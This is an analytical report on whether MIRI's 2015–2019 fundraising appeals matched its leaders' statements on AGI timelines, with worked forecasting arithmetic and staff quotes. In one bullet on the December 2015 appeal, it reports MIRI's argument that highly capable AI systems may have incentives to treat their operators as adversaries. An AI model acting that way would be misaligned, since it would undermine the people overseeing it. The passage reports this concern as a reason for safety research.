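# MIRI's fundraising appeals and its statements on when AGI will arrive

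## What is MIRI, and what exactly is being compared?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff study how to make smarter-than-human AI systems safe, which is roughly how Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, described its work to a group of US senators in his *Written statement* (2023). MIRI depends on donations, and in its public appeals it has often said that its work is urgent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known co-founder, has meanwhile mostly declined to say when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. Readers of both may reasonably wonder how the work can be urgent if nobody can say when such AI will arrive. The answer depends on what MIRI told its donors and who at MIRI said it.

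Yudkowsky founded the organization with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was nearly the opposite of its present one. According to MIRI's January 2024 mission update, written by Bourgon, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption when he looked into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and the institute turned to that problem around 2003. It still planned to build smarter-than-human AI itself. Until 2006, the purpose on its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on a reference wiki. The institute took its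 present name in January 2013 and that year cut back its public outreach in favour of mathematical research on alignment. From 2017 to 2020 it pursued a more engineering-heavy research programme, and by the start of 2024 it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research.

Three people ran MIRI in the years that matter here. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, became executive director that November and stayed until 2015. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, succeeded him. Bourgon, on the staff since 2012, took over in 2023, and Soares became president. The 2023 change partly formalized an existing division of labour. MIRI said when announcing it that Soares had for years concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon handled much of the daily running. Bourgon had also managed the finances since 2016, when MIRI made him chief operating officer.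 Yudkowsky held none of these posts.

MIRI's money came from rich backers and a wider circle of supporters. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and according to Timelines he and his foundation remained important funders until 2015. Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched another $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. Several of the larger donors first came across MIRI through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, so his personal writing brought in money even when he wasn't asking for it. MIRI (2015) set five targets for its summer fundraiser. The lowest, $250,000, was enough to continue current operations, hire one to three more researchers and maintain a twelve-month runway, meaning enough reserves to operate for a year. A charity that plans around one year's reserves has to ask for money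 regularly, whatever it believes about AI, so it is worth checking whether its sense of urgency followed its beliefs or its finances.

### AGI, timelines and medians

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The definition is about what machines can do, regardless of how they do it. Muehlhauser reviewed research on AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project in October 2015, after he had left MIRI. He thought capabilities were more important to forecast than the methods behind them, and probably easier.

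Writers on the subject also use "human-level AI", "strong AI", "smarter-than-human AI" and "superintelligence", and these terms do not always mean the same thing. In surveys reported in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2040. They gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 study guide to the book. Two dates that seem to conflict may therefore refer to different things.

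A timeline is a person's or group's view of when AGI will arrive, best stated as probabilities over years. The median is the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2085. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. Her median is 2045, but she is not predicting that AGI will arrive in that particular year. She gives it a 40% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2045, which averages only 2% per year. She can therefore truthfully say "I cannot name a year" and still have probabilities definite enough to bet on.

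In a passage prefacing *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat transcript from September 2021, Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85% but didn't name a year when it would arrive.

Yudkowsky, who had published forecasts with specific dates when he was younger, made the general argument in a 2006 post titled *I don't know*. The post is a transcript of a chat in which someone asks him how many apples are on a tree that neither of them has seen. Yudkowsky answers 10 to 1000. He adds that he would accept a bet at a million to one on whether the tree has fewer than twenty, and that his willingness to bet shows he has assigned a probability, whether he admits it or not. He concludes that "I don't know" is "always something to say, not to think". But he also grants that saying it can be a good way to stay out of trouble, and that what to tell an audience is a separate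 question from what to believe. By his own account, then, a public refusal to give a date is weak evidence about the probabilities the speaker has in mind.

Some readers later used the post to criticize him. In 2011, after Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez that he did not know when an intelligence explosion (rapid self-improvement by AI) would occur, a commenter in the discussion thread *What To Do* accused him of hypocrisy. Another replied that refusing to give any probabilities is entirely different from refusing to give a narrower forecast than the evidence allows. A better objection later in the thread was that the more widely a person spreads the probability, the less of it falls in the near future, and the safer that person should feel. This is true for someone who has been confident that AGI is near, but not if the median stays the same. For example, a forecaster certain that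 AGI will come between 2040 and 2050 gives it no chance of arriving in the decade after 2015, while the forecaster above, with much the same median, gives it a 10% chance.

### Three kinds of urgency

A fundraising appeal can be urgent for several reasons, and the date of AGI is only one of them. The three labels below are this report's own categories, and MIRI does not use them.

A calendar claim is a claim that AGI itself is likely to arrive soon. An invented example is: "AGI will probably be here within fifteen years, so please give this winter." Time can prove such a claim wrong, which makes it the riskiest of the three for the person who signs it. Bourgon's 2024 update loosely defines "soon" in a footnote: there is a lot of uncertainty, but AGI may well be only a few years away and no longer seems likely to be thirty or more. One reader, responding to the Baez interview in *Timescales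 Matter*, described the question of timescales as among the most important in deciding what to do with each moment, and the uncertainty about it as almost physically painful.

A lead-time claim is a claim that the work needed may take longer than the time left before AGI, whatever the arrival date. An example is "The theory could take thirty years to work out, and nobody can promise us thirty years." The forecaster of 2015 gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2045, when a thirty-year project started at once would end. She also thinks it 90% likely that the next ten years will pass without AGI. She therefore has good reason to hurry, even though she has no reason to announce that AGI is near. A lead-time claim still depends on a forecast, because the thirty-year project could wait if she were sure that AGI was two centuries off. The claim requires a fair amount of probability that AGI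 will arrive before the work is finished. It also requires an estimate of how long the work will take, which may be harder to check than any date for AGI.

An opportunity claim is a claim that money does more good now than later for reasons other than when AGI will arrive. An example is "A supporter will double every gift that reaches us by 31 December", which even someone who expected AGI in 2200 could honestly say. The matching offers from Thiel, Tallinn and Evans gave MIRI grounds for such claims.

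The appeals mix the three kinds of claim, sometimes in one sentence, and a phrase like "a critical time" could belong to any of them. A claim's kind depends on what would make it false. A calendar claim would be false if AGI arrived late. A lead-time claim would still be true then, but would be false if the research turned out to be quick and easy.

### Who speaks for MIRI

The comparison draws on three groups of sources. The first is MIRI's public appeals for donations. The second is its strategy updates and recruiting posts, in which its leaders explain their plans or try to hire people. Because these have a different purpose, they help show whether MIRI described the future differently when it wanted money. The third is what Yudkowsky has written or said in his own name, in essays, interviews and bets. A typical example is his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in which he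 treats "AGI eventually" as predictable but says that almost nobody gets the timing of a technology right until it is two years away, and often not even then.

People at MIRI other than Yudkowsky signed the appeals, so a mismatch between the appeals and his statements is limited evidence of inconsistency. If a signer thinks AGI is probably near and Yudkowsky says that nobody can time it, they may just disagree. The charge of inconsistency is stronger when the same person says different things to donors and to others, or when MIRI speaks as "we" to both audiences.

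There is good evidence that people at MIRI disagree. In the fall of 2023, it polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. MIRI reported in its 2024 update that the median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. A majority said under ten years, but one person said 52, which raised the mean and barely affected the median. Writing "we expect AGI in nine years" based on that poll would have fairly described the middle of the group but badly misrepresented at least one member. The same update includes a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, who thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and wanted it to keep a substantial focus there. MIRI deserves credit for publishing these disagreements, which show that "MIRI believes" is often shorthand for what most of its leaders believed at the time.

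### MIRI's position before 2015

*When Will AI Be Created?*, a blog post Muehlhauser wrote as MIRI's executive director in May 2013, was the closest MIRI had come to a public position on predicting AGI before the appeals considered here. That week, Kevin Drum wrote in *Mother Jones* that he expected AI as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* seemed roughly to agree.

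Muehlhauser found problems with all the usual ways of predicting when AGI will arrive. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* summarizes his argument. He suspected that surveys of experts over-sampled the optimists, and research on forecasting suggested that experts are bad at this kind of prediction. Extrapolating from hardware was unlikely to work, because AGI also needs software, and progress in software is uneven and hard to measure. Progress might also speed up or slow down because of events such as an end to the steady improvement of computer chips or a collapse of society. Informed people's estimates ranged from a few decades to a thousand years. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred.

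This advice is less restrictive than it may look. If "confident" means 90% sure, a person could follow it with a median of 2030 or 2120, provided they left at least a tenth of their probability on the far side of each cutoff date. It does rule out saying that AGI is nearly certain to arrive by 2043.

Muehlhauser named four methods that might improve forecasts: making explicit quantitative predictions, pooling many people's predictions, looking for concrete signposts, and breaking a complicated question into simpler ones. Nine days later, MIRI (2013) followed up on the first two, using the example of a forecasting programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

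Some of the evidence for caution had come from MIRI itself. In 2012, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who was then at MIRI, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that they contradicted one another. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, later showed in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the paper's comparison between experts and non-experts did not hold up, because it relied on a misread spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction. The finding that the predictions contradicted one another does not depend on that column.

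The 2014 study guide contains a rough calculation that bears more directly on fundraising. Predictions that people volunteered in public tended to be zero to 23 years earlier than those similar people gave in surveys. The guide describes this comparison as very cursory, and selection could explain the gap, since people who expect little to happen soon rarely write books saying so. Still, an appeal is a public statement by people who have built their careers around AGI, so on this evidence its dates, if it gave any, would be expected to fall on the early side. A 2015 appeal that promised donors AGI within thirty years would also have departed from what Muehlhauser had published two years before, while one based on the need for lead time would not have.

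## Why did the 2015 and 2016 fundraisers say donors should give now?

Nate Soares took over as MIRI's executive director at the start of June 2015 and launched his first fundraiser that summer. In the appeal, MIRI told donors that alignment research had reached a critical juncture and that "time is of the essence if we want to capitalize on our new opportunities". MIRI tied the urgency to these opportunities and gave no date for AGI in the appeal.

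Those opportunities were about a year old. In the summer of 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had just come out, and mainstream discussions of AI hardly touched on long-term risks. By the summer of 2015, leading AI researchers had met in Puerto Rico with the groups that worried about those risks, Elon Musk had given $10 million for a programme of safety grants, and the top AI conferences had announced their first safety workshops. Soares thought MIRI could shape the young field's priorities if it grew quickly. Soares (2015) explained the urgency more fully in a version for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He wrote that the new momentum might dissipate over the next few years, or that researchers might direct it all to short-term projects such as making drones and driverless cars safer.

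These are opportunity claims. They could be true even if AGI arrived in 2100, but they would be false if AI researchers in 2018 were just as open to influence and just as short of money as they were in 2015.

The forum version also makes a claim about lead time, in a passage on why AI matters. Soares argued that superintelligence might come very soon after human-level AI, perhaps because funding would jump or because AI systems would speed up AI research. He said engineers probably can't add safety at the last minute, so people who wait until superintelligence looks imminent may have too little time to prepare. His most specific statement about timing was that most top researchers expected software to overtake human intelligence "sometime this century", meaning within the next 85 years, provided the field kept advancing.

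### $10 million today or $20 million in five years

Soares made his boldest statement about timing in *Why Now Matters*, a companion post that MIRI published during the drive. People often asked him whether donating now was more important than donating later. He answered with "an emphatic yes" and said he would very likely take $10 million today over $20 million in five years.

Soares gave two reasons, and in neither did he say when AGI would arrive. The first was that large funders were probably on their way. The National Science Foundation seemed like it might start funding AI safety research, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had already received some money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for work on value alignment. Soares granted that the money might never come, or might go to the wrong places, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology. But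 if he had to bet, he would bet that alignment funding would be much easier to find in five years. The second reason was that early growth shapes a field. Researchers had little consensus on how to approach the problem, so the people working on it in 2015 could influence the field's methods and agenda. If MIRI waited until 2018 to start scaling up, it might already have missed several big opportunities.

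The numbers allow a rough check on whether AGI's date could have been the unstated reason. Someone who prefers $10 million now to $20 million in five years is discounting later money by at least about 14.9% a year, since 10 × 1.149^5 ≈ 20. Ordinary interest doesn't explain a rate this high, because at 5% a year $10 million grows to only $12.8 million in five years.

Suppose, for illustration, that later money is worth less only because AGI might arrive first and make it useless, and that the risk of this is the same every year. If the median arrival date for AGI is M years away, the chance that it has not arrived after five years is 2^(−5/M). For $20 million in 2020 to be worth no more than $10 million in 2015, that chance has to be a half or less, so the median has to be five years or less. The table compares a five-year median with medians of 15 and 150 years, which MIRI mentioned to donors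 in 2016.

| Median time to AGI | Chance of AGI within five years | Value today of $20 million in five years | Yearly discount | Share of Soares's discount explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | $10.0 million | 14.9% | All of it |
| 15 years | 21% | $15.9 million | 4.7% | About a third |
| 150 years | 2% | $19.5 million | 0.5% | About a thirtieth |

Soares himself thought AGI was unlikely to arrive within five years. A few weeks before the fundraiser, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him when he expected AI to arrive. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) replied "Eventually" and gave a 90% confidence interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", assuming no global catastrophe came first, but added "That is to say, I don't know." If he split the remaining 10% equally between earlier and later dates, which he didn't specify, he gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by mid-2020.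 That risk alone would have reduced the $20 million to $19 million, so other reasons would have had to account for the rest of the gap.

This calculation leaves out the fact that money arriving in 2020 has less time to do good, even if AGI has not arrived by then. If a donation's value is proportional to the years left in which to use it, this effect alone would justify the choice for someone who was sure that AGI was ten years away. For someone sure that it was forty years away, the loss would be one eighth of the donation's value. Soares's wide interval included both possibilities, so his timeline could have contributed to his preference, but it probably didn't account for most of it.

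The reason he put first could have done so. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift was five times their combined annual budget. On the rough assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much when a field's total funding doubles, one doubling in five years would make $10 million in 2015 as good as $20 million in 2020. The assumption works better for small gifts than for $10 million, which was about ten times MIRI's annual budget. Still, Soares thought funding could much more than double. In the June thread he wrote that his expectations for the next five years ranged from the whole thing having been a nice fad to billions of dollars flowing into the field.

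Events supported his forecast about funders. Just over a year later, MIRI (2016) reported a $500,000 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker that was also supporting a new centre under Russell at Berkeley. It is harder to say whether early growth mattered as much as he claimed, because nobody can know what would have happened if MIRI had waited until 2018.

### "50 years or more away"

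MIRI held another fundraiser in December 2015. Near the top of the appeal, MIRI (2015) wrote, "Smarter-than-human AI may be 50 years or more away." This estimate is at the far end of Soares's interval of 5 to 80 years, so MIRI was probably not trying to frighten donors with a date.

He then listed four reasons to begin work "today" anyway:

- Humans seem to be nowhere near the physical limits of intelligence, and even a modest advantage could be decisive for an AI system.
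- The more inventive a system is in meeting its goals, the harder it is to specify the right goal.
- Highly capable systems are likely to have incentives to treat their operators as adversaries.
- Progress in AI is likely to accelerate as systems approach human ability in skills like software engineering.

Only the last of these is about time. The other three explain why the problem is serious and difficult, and they would be just as true if AGI were two centuries away. To explain why donors should give that winter, Soares referred them back to the opportunities in *Why Now Matters*. The drive raised $351,298, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016).

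In the June thread, Soares had used an analogy to strangelets, hypothetical particles that, on some theories, could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. He said that if society were spending billions of dollars on making strangelets and almost nothing on containing them, and seemed likely to succeed sometime in the next hundred years, strangelet safety would be an extremely worthy cause. His argument depends on the danger arriving within a century and the precautions being neglected, so it works about as well if the danger is 90 years away as if it is 10.

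Soares went further in another answer in the thread, after the researcher Wei Dai asked whether MIRI's work might do harm by helping others build dangerous AI. Soares accepted that a good theory of reasoning about uncertain mathematics, one of MIRI's main research topics, would quite likely make AGI arrive sooner. He said he would still prefer ten years that ended with systems on solid theoretical foundations to twenty years, with nineteen spent on hacks and one on patches. He was therefore willing to give up time for better preparation, which makes sense if the danger is being unprepared when AGI arrives, the concern behind a lead-time claim.

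### "15 years away, or 150 years"

MIRI ran only one fundraiser in 2016, from mid-September to the end of October. The main version of the appeal again gave no date for AGI. MIRI called future developments in AI highly uncertain and said it therefore focused on work likely to be useful in many scenarios. In a caveat to a sketch of how things might go well, Soares noted that different timeline forecasts could have very different policy implications, but he did not choose between them.

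*MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a longer version of the case that Soares posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, said that it was hard to predict when smarter-than-human AI would arrive and that "it could be 15 years away, or 150 years". Soares credited this to the Open Philanthropy Project. The range runs from 2031 to 2166, with no probability given for either end. A donor could not have learned from it whether Soares thought the earlier date had a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and those two estimates might call for quite different decisions.

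He argued for urgency with two claims about lead time. He wrote that progress would probably speed up as AI got close to human ability, leaving researchers "little time to shift research directions" once they could see AGI coming. He also thought that aligning AI might well prove many times harder than building it, and that if so, the world was badly misallocating its research effort.

Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, had set out the argument about acceleration in *When AI Accelerates AI*, which MIRI published during the summer 2015 drive. He began by conceding that the usual case for safety work doesn't tell anyone when smarter-than-human AI will be developed. Why not wait, then, until it is closer? People who start too early may work on the wrong problems. Bensinger replied that starting too late costs far more, and that several things could shorten the time available:

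- Automating science and engineering would partly automate AI research too.
- If AGI is very hard to build, people may first need to invent other technologies that speed up research generally.
- A few theoretical insights in quick succession could remove a bottleneck, and if hardware had meanwhile become cheap, the jump would be larger.
- Success would attract investment, especially in a race.

If these forces speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, a plan based on today's pace will overestimate how long safety researchers have. Bensinger considered two ways safety work might keep up. Interest in safety could grow as AGI approached, but investment in capabilities could grow along with it. Researchers could also delegate safety work to advanced AI systems, but he thought it would take a special effort to be able to do that safely before they could delegate a comparable amount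 of capabilities work.

He made clear that he was not claiming AGI was near. Some of his reasons, such as the possibility that AGI is extremely difficult, imply that it may be further away than many researchers expect. He argued that if progress is uneven, AGI may keep seeming about as far away as before until shortly before someone builds it.

The strongest part of the argument is that AGI may look equally distant until just before it arrives. If so, nobody can safely wait for a signal, and a field of safety research ought to exist well in advance. But this argument would have been as good in 2006 as it was in 2016, and another decade without AGI would not weaken it much. It is a reason to want early work, but it doesn't show why donors should give in October 2016 rather than October 2018. Only a claim that donations would do more good now than later could show that. The claim of this kind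 that MIRI made in 2016 was modest, and its deadline came from MIRI's own planning. In a December update, MIRI said that donations at that time would have an especially large effect on its hiring plans for 2017 and 2018.

### What MIRI's staff said about timelines during the 2016 drive

On 12 October, during the fundraiser, MIRI's staff took questions on the same forum. One reader asked whether they shared the Open Philanthropy Project's view that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society roughly as much as the industrial revolution did, had more than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow, said that she did (MIRI, 2016). She said she would watch for signs such as how well current algorithms did on tasks requiring various abilities, how much their performance depended on programmers adjusting them to each task, and whether many credible researchers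 thought transformative AI was close.

Taylor was also the lead author of MIRI's new research agenda on machine learning. She said that when designing it, she and her colleagues had asked what they would work on if they knew that the technology for AGI would exist in about 20 years and would resemble the deep learning of the time. Half of MIRI's research team had started on this agenda. In the comments on the fundraising post, a MIRI researcher said the agenda was based on the relatively pessimistic premise that there might not be much time for alignment research before AGI.

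Half the team was therefore planning for AGI in about 20 years, while the appeal on the same forum allowed for 150. These positions can be consistent. Taylor explained that if AGI comes soon, people will have done less safety research by then, so early scenarios are more neglected and an extra researcher can do more good by preparing for them. A group could follow this reasoning while giving an early arrival only a 10% or 20% chance. MIRI gave these answers in public, to the audience it was asking for money, but donors who read only the appeal would have understood MIRI's thinking less well than those who read the comments.

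Other staff members discussed timelines without giving numbers. Bensinger said that more money for cutting-edge AI research, including the founding of OpenAI, shortened timelines to AGI, and that MIRI was giving slightly more attention to work that would help if AGI came soon. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a research associate, said he would probably do something different if MIRI's research were too slow, the wider field were too hard to influence, and his own estimate of the time left were short enough. The staff did not answer two readers in MIRI's thread who asked directly about short timelines. One asked what they would do on credible evidence that Google would create AGI within five years, and the other asked the same about strong AI within one year. The staff left other questions unanswered too, so their silence on these two means little. MIRI's timelines shortened in 2017.

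### Was it a need?

Some donors accepted that timing mattered but doubted that MIRI needed the money. On LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, one reader of *Why Now Matters* summarized MIRI's position as having enough money to run and to grow, but not to grow even faster, "and you call that a need". MIRI replied that Soares had not used the word "need", but that the summary was otherwise right. Recent grants and gifts would pay for a research team of five while keeping a year's runway. With more money, MIRI could expand the team to ten people and start new projects.

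The reply was accurate about *Why Now Matters*. But in the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares had written that MIRI would soon be unable to hire more researchers or take on more projects without more funding, which sounds much more like a need. In June he had said that the bottleneck was talent, and that money would probably become the bottleneck again by the end of the year, once new researchers had joined. His statements are compatible if "soon" means after the next few hires. Another commenter thought MIRI was hiding its best argument, which was that it had to grow early to influence the field before others did. According to the commenter, even people who agreed with this thought MIRI was asking for more than it needed, because it hadn't connected the fundraiser to that goal.

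A small donor in the same discussion, who had given $50 the year before and $100 the previous week, was considering giving more but lacked the training to judge MIRI's research. The donor would find it easier to trust MIRI once mainstream AI researchers were working with it, but thought donations would do less good by then. Soares's comparison of $10 million with $20 million leaves out the better information this donor would get by waiting about whether the research was worth funding. If a donor thinks there is an even chance that the work is useless and expects to know within five years, waiting gives them an even chance of avoiding a wasted donation. That would roughly cancel out a halving in the money's value.

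In 2016 this became the main objection. Gregory, a commenter who had first criticized MIRI's lack of tangible results more than four years earlier, noted that the Open Philanthropy Project had put a great deal of effort into reviewing MIRI's research and remained unconvinced. He did not think MIRI's assurances justified raising over a million dollars more. In his replies on MIRI's post, Soares blamed much of the disagreement on his own failures to explain the research. He also agreed that donors who disliked risk were right to wait for clearer signs of success.

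Donations were running well below what he had expected, and he said he would be concerned if donors had concluded that the Open Philanthropy Project would now take care of MIRI. In 2015 he had told donors that their money would be worth less once large funders arrived. One had since arrived, so some donors may have given less because they believed him.

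## Did the 2017 to 2019 appeals tell donors that AGI might be nearer?

In an April 2017 strategy update, MIRI announced that its senior staff had come to think shorter AGI timelines were more likely. In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI linked to the update but did not repeat this conclusion. It also kept its most urgent language out of its 2018 and 2019 appeals.

### The April 2017 strategy update

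Rob Bensinger wrote MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) and credited the ideas in it to Soares. He listed four recent developments behind the change, and noted that the list was far from complete:

- AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded, so more top talent would probably go into it.
- AGI was attracting more scholarly attention, and leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab had made it their stated goal.
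- Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without any new conceptual breakthrough.

The first three are about how much effort was going into AI. They are reasons to expect faster progress, but they don't show how much remained to be done. AlphaGo was evidence about that. MIRI said AlphaGo led it to lower its estimate of how many major conceptual breakthroughs AI would need to rival people in other domains. The inference is reasonable but limited, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human work has neither.

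MIRI's researchers did not agree on when AGI would arrive. Their aggregated estimate put "medium-to-high probability" on the research community not having developed AGI by 2035, a year MIRI offered as an example. On average, though, they gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI does not appear to have published the individual estimates, and it gave no number for the aggregate.

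MIRI gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would *not* arrive by 2035. It was claiming that an early arrival had become more likely, which is weaker than claiming that it was likely. How much weaker depends on what "medium-to-high" means. As an illustration, if AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already, and p is the probability that it doesn't arrive in the 18 years from 2017 to 2035, then the median arrival time is 18 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1/p) years after 2017.

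| Chance of no AGI by 2035 | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2035 |
| 60% | 40% | 2041 |
| 70% | 30% | 2052 |
| 80% | 20% | 2073 |

All four rows are fair readings of MIRI's phrase, and their medians are up to 38 years apart. For comparison, the median estimate from machine-learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was 2057 for high-level machine intelligence, a demanding version of human-level AI. A reader of MIRI's update could tell which way its views had moved, but not whether MIRI now expected AGI earlier or later than the wider field.

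The change affected MIRI's plans in two main ways. If AGI came soon, few important new organizations would have time to enter the field, so MIRI wanted closer relationships with the ones already there, especially OpenAI and DeepMind. Short timelines also favoured research that could produce results quickly, and made it more likely that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the time. MIRI said it had already been moving in both directions and was now doing so faster and with more confidence.

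MIRI also became more secretive. It planned to explore some very preliminary safety research in 2017 and to keep that work private until at least late in the year. It wanted to avoid speeding up AGI, which would leave less time for alignment research, and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of publishing each result. Two years earlier, Soares had said he would accept AGI arriving ten years sooner in return for solid theoretical foundations. The new policy is consistent with that, since private research could improve the foundations without bringing AGI closer. But MIRI was now taking practical steps to avoid shortening the time before AGI, which it hadn't emphasized in its 2015 and 2016 appeals.

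In the update, MIRI gave a budget of $2.1–2.5 million for the year and warned that it might go back to holding two fundraisers a year, but it did not ask for donations.

### The December 2017 appeal

MIRI launched its next fundraiser on 1 December 2017. In the appeal, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was exploring new research directions after "recent changes to our overall picture of the strategic landscape". It did not tell them there that its views had shifted towards shorter timelines. For more on its new views, it referred them to the April update and to Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which argues that people who wait for a clear public signal that AGI is close will act too late.

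The appeal does discuss time in a long section on strategy. MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, a good long-run future, and worked backwards to what people would have to do first. Humanity would need a stable period to decide what kind of future it wanted. To get there, it would have to end the immediate danger from AGI, and MIRI thought the most likely way to do that was for a responsible project to build a limited, aligned AGI and use it for a small set of engineering tasks. The developers would need to understand their system well. They could not easily add that understanding at the end, so researchers would have to steer the field towards understandable designs in advance.

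MIRI came closest to giving a date when it wrote that people would have to respond under time pressure if "AGI carries a significant chance" of causing a catastrophe "over the next few decades". It gave no probability for this, and "the next few decades" could mean up to 2037 or up to 2057. MIRI was firmer about lead time. It did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them "without long, multi-year delays", and thought a responsible project would need enough of a lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety.

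MIRI based the amounts it asked for on its hiring plans. It wanted to add around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and set three targets:

- $625,000 would let it pursue its hiring plan in 2018, but it would probably have to slow or stop growing in 2019.
- $850,000 would pay for the full two-year plan.
- $1.25 million would let it hire about twice as fast, or pay higher salaries.

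All three assumed a year and a half of reserves, up from the one year MIRI had used before, because the organization was now larger. It was also better funded, with $1.25 million a year from the Open Philanthropy Project and a separate donation of $1.01 million.

MIRI then wrote that this "may be a better year than usual" for long-time supporters to consider funding other projects. It qualified this by saying that it knew of no other use for extra money that it valued more highly, and that the result of the fundraiser would affect its growth. But a charity trying to profit from shorter timelines would hardly have told its long-time supporters this. MIRI's reserves allowed it to be relaxed about fundraising, but it could still have told donors that AGI now looked closer and asked them to give more than ever.

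### "Haste is essential"

MIRI used much more urgent language the following November, in a long post about its research and hiring. According to a footnote, several staff members wrote the post, and Soares (2018) signed it to show that he endorsed it. The post was about "deconfusion", his word for making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He thought researchers were still confused about basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. MIRI had begun building software to test new ideas about this. It had previously needed a rare kind of mathematician, but it could now use good engineers from many backgrounds.

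Near the start, he wrote that "our view implies that haste is essential". He saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe. He said that he and his colleagues were "quite uncertain" about when "humanity's collective deadline" would come, but that many of them were somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent progress in machine learning. Later in the post he acknowledged "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI", but said many staff considered short timelines at least plausible.

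When a deadline's date is unknown, the main worry is lead time, and Soares made a good argument about lead time elsewhere in the post. He believed that deconfusion was probably a serial problem, meaning that researchers have to clear up some confusions before they can clear up others. If a problem takes ten steps of a year each, and each step depends on the one before, hiring ten times as many people won't solve it in one year, so money that arrived late could not make up for a late start. Even donors who thought AGI was decades away would have had reason to take this seriously. But Soares used the argument to explain why MIRI was concentrating on research rather than trying to influence the wider field.

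The post was a recruiting pitch as well as a research update. MIRI was looking for anyone who could speed up its work, and Soares told readers that they did not need a PhD or experience in machine learning. When he mentioned money, it was mostly to say that funding seemed like less of a bottleneck than it used to be, though still something of one. Bensinger (2018) shared the post on LessWrong on 22 November in *On MIRI's new research directions*. A moderator there described it as a set of organizational updates "plus a hiring pitch" and said it also contained important theory.

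MIRI opened its fundraiser four days later, on 26 November. In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2018) wrote almost entirely about budgets and hiring. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or up to $5.5 million if hiring went well, and had raised about $4.3 million so far in 2018. Its two fundraising targets, $500,000 and $1.2 million, were the differences between those spending figures and the amount raised. It already had about a year and a half of reserves. To show that it could use unexpected money well, it listed what it had done with the previous year's surplus, including more recruiting workshops, better salaries and a larger internship programme.

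MIRI did not mention a deadline or alarm about machine learning in the appeal. The only trace of the urgency is in a paragraph quoted from Soares's post, which says MIRI wanted to hire people who took seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment "(quickly!)". The time pressure on donors came from three matching campaigns that MIRI was taking part in around Giving Tuesday, an annual day of charitable giving that fell on 27 November. Some gifts were worth more if donors made them that week.

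MIRI may have made its urgent arguments only to engineers because it needed engineers more than money. It spent less than planned in 2017 because staff turnover left it with fewer new researchers than expected, and by November 2018 it had made only two of the ten hires it wanted by the end of 2019. An engineer thinking of leaving a well-paid job also needs a stronger reason to hurry than a donor deciding whether to give. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the number of hires determined how much money MIRI needed, so a reason to hire quickly was also a reason to donate.

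### The 2019 appeal

By December 2019, MIRI's research staff had grown by eight, and a ninth new member was due to join in February. Its spending had grown even faster, from $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019. This growth is consistent with what Soares had written about haste, even if MIRI's appeals were less urgent in tone.

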